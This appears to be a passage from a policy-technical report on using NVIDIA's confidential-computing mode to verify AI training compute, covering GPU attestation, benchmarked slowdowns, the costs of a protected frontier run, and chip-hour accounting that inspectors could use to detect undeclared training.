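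Publishing the verifier's code is the easiest of these measures, and the others depend on it. Customers can read the code to confirm that it releases only one answer, but they also have to look for less obvious leaks. A program designed to leak data could take slightly longer to finish when a secret number was large, or hide data in the random values that some digital signatures contain. Programmers can prevent these leaks by making every run take the same time and by using signatures without random values.

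Anyone can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code and see what data leaves a machine, but the code can't show how long NVIDIA keeps that data or who asks for it.

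## Whether protection can cover whole clusters, and at what cost

Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs at once, but each GPU attestation report covers only one. If a developer trains a model on 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers, a verifier who wants to count the operations needs evidence about every GPU and the confidential virtual machines that control them. The verifier also has to know that the GPUs were working on the declared model.

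The links between chips need protection as much as the chips do, because an unprotected cable can leak data that is secure inside the chips at both ends. An operator who can also alter the traffic could bring in results from undeclared chips.

The largest clusters are bigger still. Google Cloud can connect 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, or nearly a million across several sites, according to *Google Nvidia Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion*.

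### From one GPU to a rack

The largest protected group has grown from 1 GPU in the H100's original CC mode to 72 in the Vera Rubin rack, so a big training run needs far fewer groups. In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA's attestation also covers the four switches that connect a Hopper server's eight GPUs.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted links between them | Groups in a 20,000-GPU run |
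|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in its original CC mode | 1 | Not applicable | 20,000 |
| Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No | 2,500 |
| B200 server | 8 | Yes | 2,500 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes | 278 |

Sina reports that NVIDIA extended its support to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, in October 2026. It is unclear whether all 72 can form one protected group, as the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack can.

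NVIDIA also limits how a server's GPUs can be divided between protected and unprotected use. For customers who run their software in containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU in a server to be in CC mode. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* require a virtual machine with several GPUs to take all the GPUs in the server. A cloud company therefore can't split an eight-GPU server between a hospital that wants four GPUs with CC mode on and a customer who wants four with it off. These rules hardly affect a large training run, which uses whole servers anyway.

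### Traffic between servers

Even with Vera Rubin, a 20,000-GPU run needs 278 protected groups, and much less is known about traffic between groups than inside them. In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads data directly from one GPU's memory and sends them to a GPU in another server, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA listed this as incompatible with CC mode in August 2025, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes CC mode as still blocking it on B200s in 2026. Without it, the data have to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and from there to the second GPU.

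Software in each virtual machine can still keep the data secret by encrypting it before it reaches the network, but speed is a problem. The benchmark did not cover traffic between servers, though it measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted route between one B200 and its CPU. A 400-gigabit network card, which is common in AI clusters, can carry 50 gigabytes a second.

To estimate roughly how much this could slow training, suppose each eight-GPU server trains its own copy of a 41-billion-parameter model, the same size as one in the benchmark. After every step, the servers average their gradients. Each GPU holds about 10 gigabytes of gradients, and the usual averaging method makes it send about 20 gigabytes and receive another 20. Direct transfers at 50 gigabytes a second in each direction would take 0.4 seconds. If one CPU core had to encrypt and decrypt all 40 gigabytes, the transfers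 would take 4 seconds. A training step on the benchmark's server took 15.8 seconds in CC mode, so the extra 3.6 seconds could lengthen the run by up to 23 per cent. Good software would avoid some of this delay by transferring data while the GPUs were still calculating.

TDISP, the standard that lets a GPU access a virtual machine's private memory, could remove the detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it. The benchmark's B200 system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin's security domain covers a single rack, and there appear to be no published speeds for protected traffic between racks.

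### What the B200 tests found

The most detailed measurements come from that benchmark, carried out in mid-2026 by Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in confidential computing. The company ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks and model files, so differences between machines cannot explain the results. In one run, the GPUs were in CC mode and the software ran in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. In the other, both protections were off.

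| Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with software adapted to CC mode | Usually under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with unadapted software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs that uses only part of its network for each token | 11% |
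| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Confidential.ai summarises these results as a performance loss of 1–3 per cent for well-configured inference, 30–40 per cent for poorly configured systems and 10–13 per cent for training. The training figure leaves out the 8-bit result, which matters because developers use 8-bit numbers to save time. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, which agrees with the inference results, but it has a commercial interest in reporting a small loss.

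Results for the H100 are now mostly of historical interest. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues found that CC mode reduced the speed of language models on H100s by 4–8 per cent, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Their models and software differed from those in the Blackwell tests, so the improvement since then is not all due to Blackwell. Their CPU tests are still useful here. Intel's protection reduced speed by about 6–11 per cent on one processor but 12–24 per cent on two, partly because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them.

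### Why some work slows down more

On a B200, submitting a command from the CPU to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds hardly matter if the command keeps the GPU busy for a second, but generating text requires many short commands. In one test, the software submitted about 185 commands per step, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

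Programmers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a whole sequence of commands and submitting it once. Confidential.ai tried this with a small program that imitated a language model. CC mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program submitted its commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them first.

The 35–39 per cent loss has a related cause. Normally, the CPU collects the latest token while the GPU starts on the next one. In CC mode, software that has not been adapted waits for the encrypted copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread fixes this.

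Software can do much less to reduce the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. On the B200s, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 11–18 per cent and raised the delay for small ones from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Running a model on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss of speed because less data crossed the links, and the four GPUs still produced 94 per cent as much text as eight did. The loss also fell with longer answers, from about 14 per cent at 256 tokens to 1 per cent at 2,048, because most of the traffic came from reading the prompt.

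GPUs exchange a lot of data at every training step, and Confidential.ai attributes its whole performance loss to encrypting that data. With 8-bit numbers, the GPUs spend less time calculating but still exchange as much data, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step.

### The price of one protected run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 B200s for 90 days with CC mode off. In the benchmark, each GPU performed 627 trillion operations a second on 16-bit training. At that speed, the run would perform about 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would take 43.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $130 million, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The table shows the cost of leaving CC mode on throughout.

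| Slowdown | Extra days | Extra GPU-hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.3 million | $13 million |
| 13% | 12 | 5.6 million | $17 million |
| 24% | 22 | 10.4 million | $31 million |

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that data-centre owners would accept an extra cost of 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with strong support from their leadership. By that standard, 10–13 per cent is too much for an ordinary regulation but might be acceptable under a treaty that the developer's government badly wanted. The delay could be a bigger objection than the money, because a rival that ignored the rules would finish about ten days earlier.

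The table includes no extra overhead for traffic between servers, so the true figures would probably be higher. It also leaves out restarts. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Filling a B200's memory takes about 52 seconds in CC mode and 4 seconds without it, which would add only six hours over 466 restarts. Attestation could take longer, but Confidential.ai did not measure it. If it added five minutes to every restart, it would add another 39 hours, or 3 per cent of the run.

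A government could avoid most of this overhead by using CC mode only to repeat a sample of the training steps afterwards. Repeating 1 per cent of the steps in CC mode would increase the total computing by about 1.1 per cent. But the TEE would not protect the records made during the original training, so the government would need another way to check whether those records were genuine.

### Accounting for undeclared work

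Even if every declared server were protected, a developer could train a forbidden model on other servers that are too old for CC mode or have it turned off.

To notice undeclared work, a government has to find out what every chip an operator owns was doing. That takes a register of chips, operators' accounts of how they used them, and inspections to check both. Suppose an operator has 100,000 registered H100s. Over a 30-day month, 72 million chip-hours are available, and the operator accounts for them as follows.

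| Reported use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 31 million | Attestation reports and training records |
| Work for cloud customers | 24 million | Bills and payments |
| Switched off or under repair | 7 million | Repair logs and visits |
| Switched on but idle | 5 million | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 5 million | None |

At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. The unexplained hours would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a developer with a gap this large every month could reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 14 months. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as jobs that crashed without leaving a record, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

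A careful cheat would have an explanation for every chip, and could list working chips as broken or invent a customer. Inspectors would therefore need to visit some of the "broken" chips and check that customers existed and had paid. Power readings would help, because a chip that is switched off should not use electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that billing records help only with cloud customers, because they don't cover companies' own data centres.

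A developer could also hide secret work by overstating how much CC mode slows its chips. Suppose a declared run needs 27 million chip-hours with CC mode off. A 13 per cent slowdown would bring this to 30.5 million. If the developer claimed a 24 per cent slowdown, it could report 33.5 million and use the extra 3 million for secret work. Inspectors could test the claim by timing part of the declared job on the same machines.

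Most of the world's chips are not on any such register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with customs and sales records could do better. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers only about 0.5 per cent of the world total.

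New chips would be much easier to register than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, and that only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. If they missed none, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. For chips without built-in security, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest measurements from outside the chip, but consider it an open question whether these would always work.

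### Who uses CC mode

Many companies now offer CC mode. Google announced the first confidential service on Blackwell GPUs in April 2026, and NVIDIA says the service lets customers use Gemini while their prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. Sina also lists Microsoft Azure and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reports that CoreWeave had Vera Rubin racks in its cloud by October, but customers may not turn on CC mode.

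Most known uses involve running finished models. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses confidential computing in its Model Vault service so that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the models so that auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. NVIDIA says its GPUs will help Apple expand Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of Apple's AI features. It also says Dell and SpaceXAI use CC mode to protect model weights on customers' premises.

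There appear to be no public figures for the share of AI chips that run in CC mode, and no public example of a frontier model trained in it from start to finish. CC mode makes more commercial sense for inference than for training. Inference often involves another company's secrets and loses only 1–3 per cent of its speed, while a developer training on its own machines would lose 10 per cent or more in exchange for protection from its own staff. A government that wanted CC mode on during training would have to require it or pay for it.

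### A test on a whole cluster

A direct way to settle the performance question is to train the same model on many racks with CC mode on and then off. MLPerf Training, a standard benchmark, already has suitable tasks, and NVIDIA (2026) published results on it for Vera Rubin racks in November 2026. An independent team could run one of these tasks both ways on 1 rack, 14 racks and 140 racks (about 10,000 GPUs) to see whether the slowdown from CC mode grows with the size of the cluster.

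The team would have to restart the machines between runs. Confidential.ai once measured a performance loss of 16 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state. The team should also switch off some servers during training, include the time needed to attest their replacements in its measurements, and capture traffic between racks to confirm that it was encrypted.

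The same cluster could be used to test the accounting. One group would secretly use 2 per cent of the chip-hours for a second training run, and inspectors would try to find it from the register, the operator's accounts and a few visits. They should also examine some months with no secret run, to measure how often they would accuse an honest operator.

If 10,000 GPUs lost less than about 5 per cent of their speed in CC mode, the slowdown would no longer be a strong argument against requiring it during training. If the loss kept rising as the team added racks, governments would do better to use CC mode only to rerun samples of a training run, at least until network cards could exchange data directly with protected GPUs.
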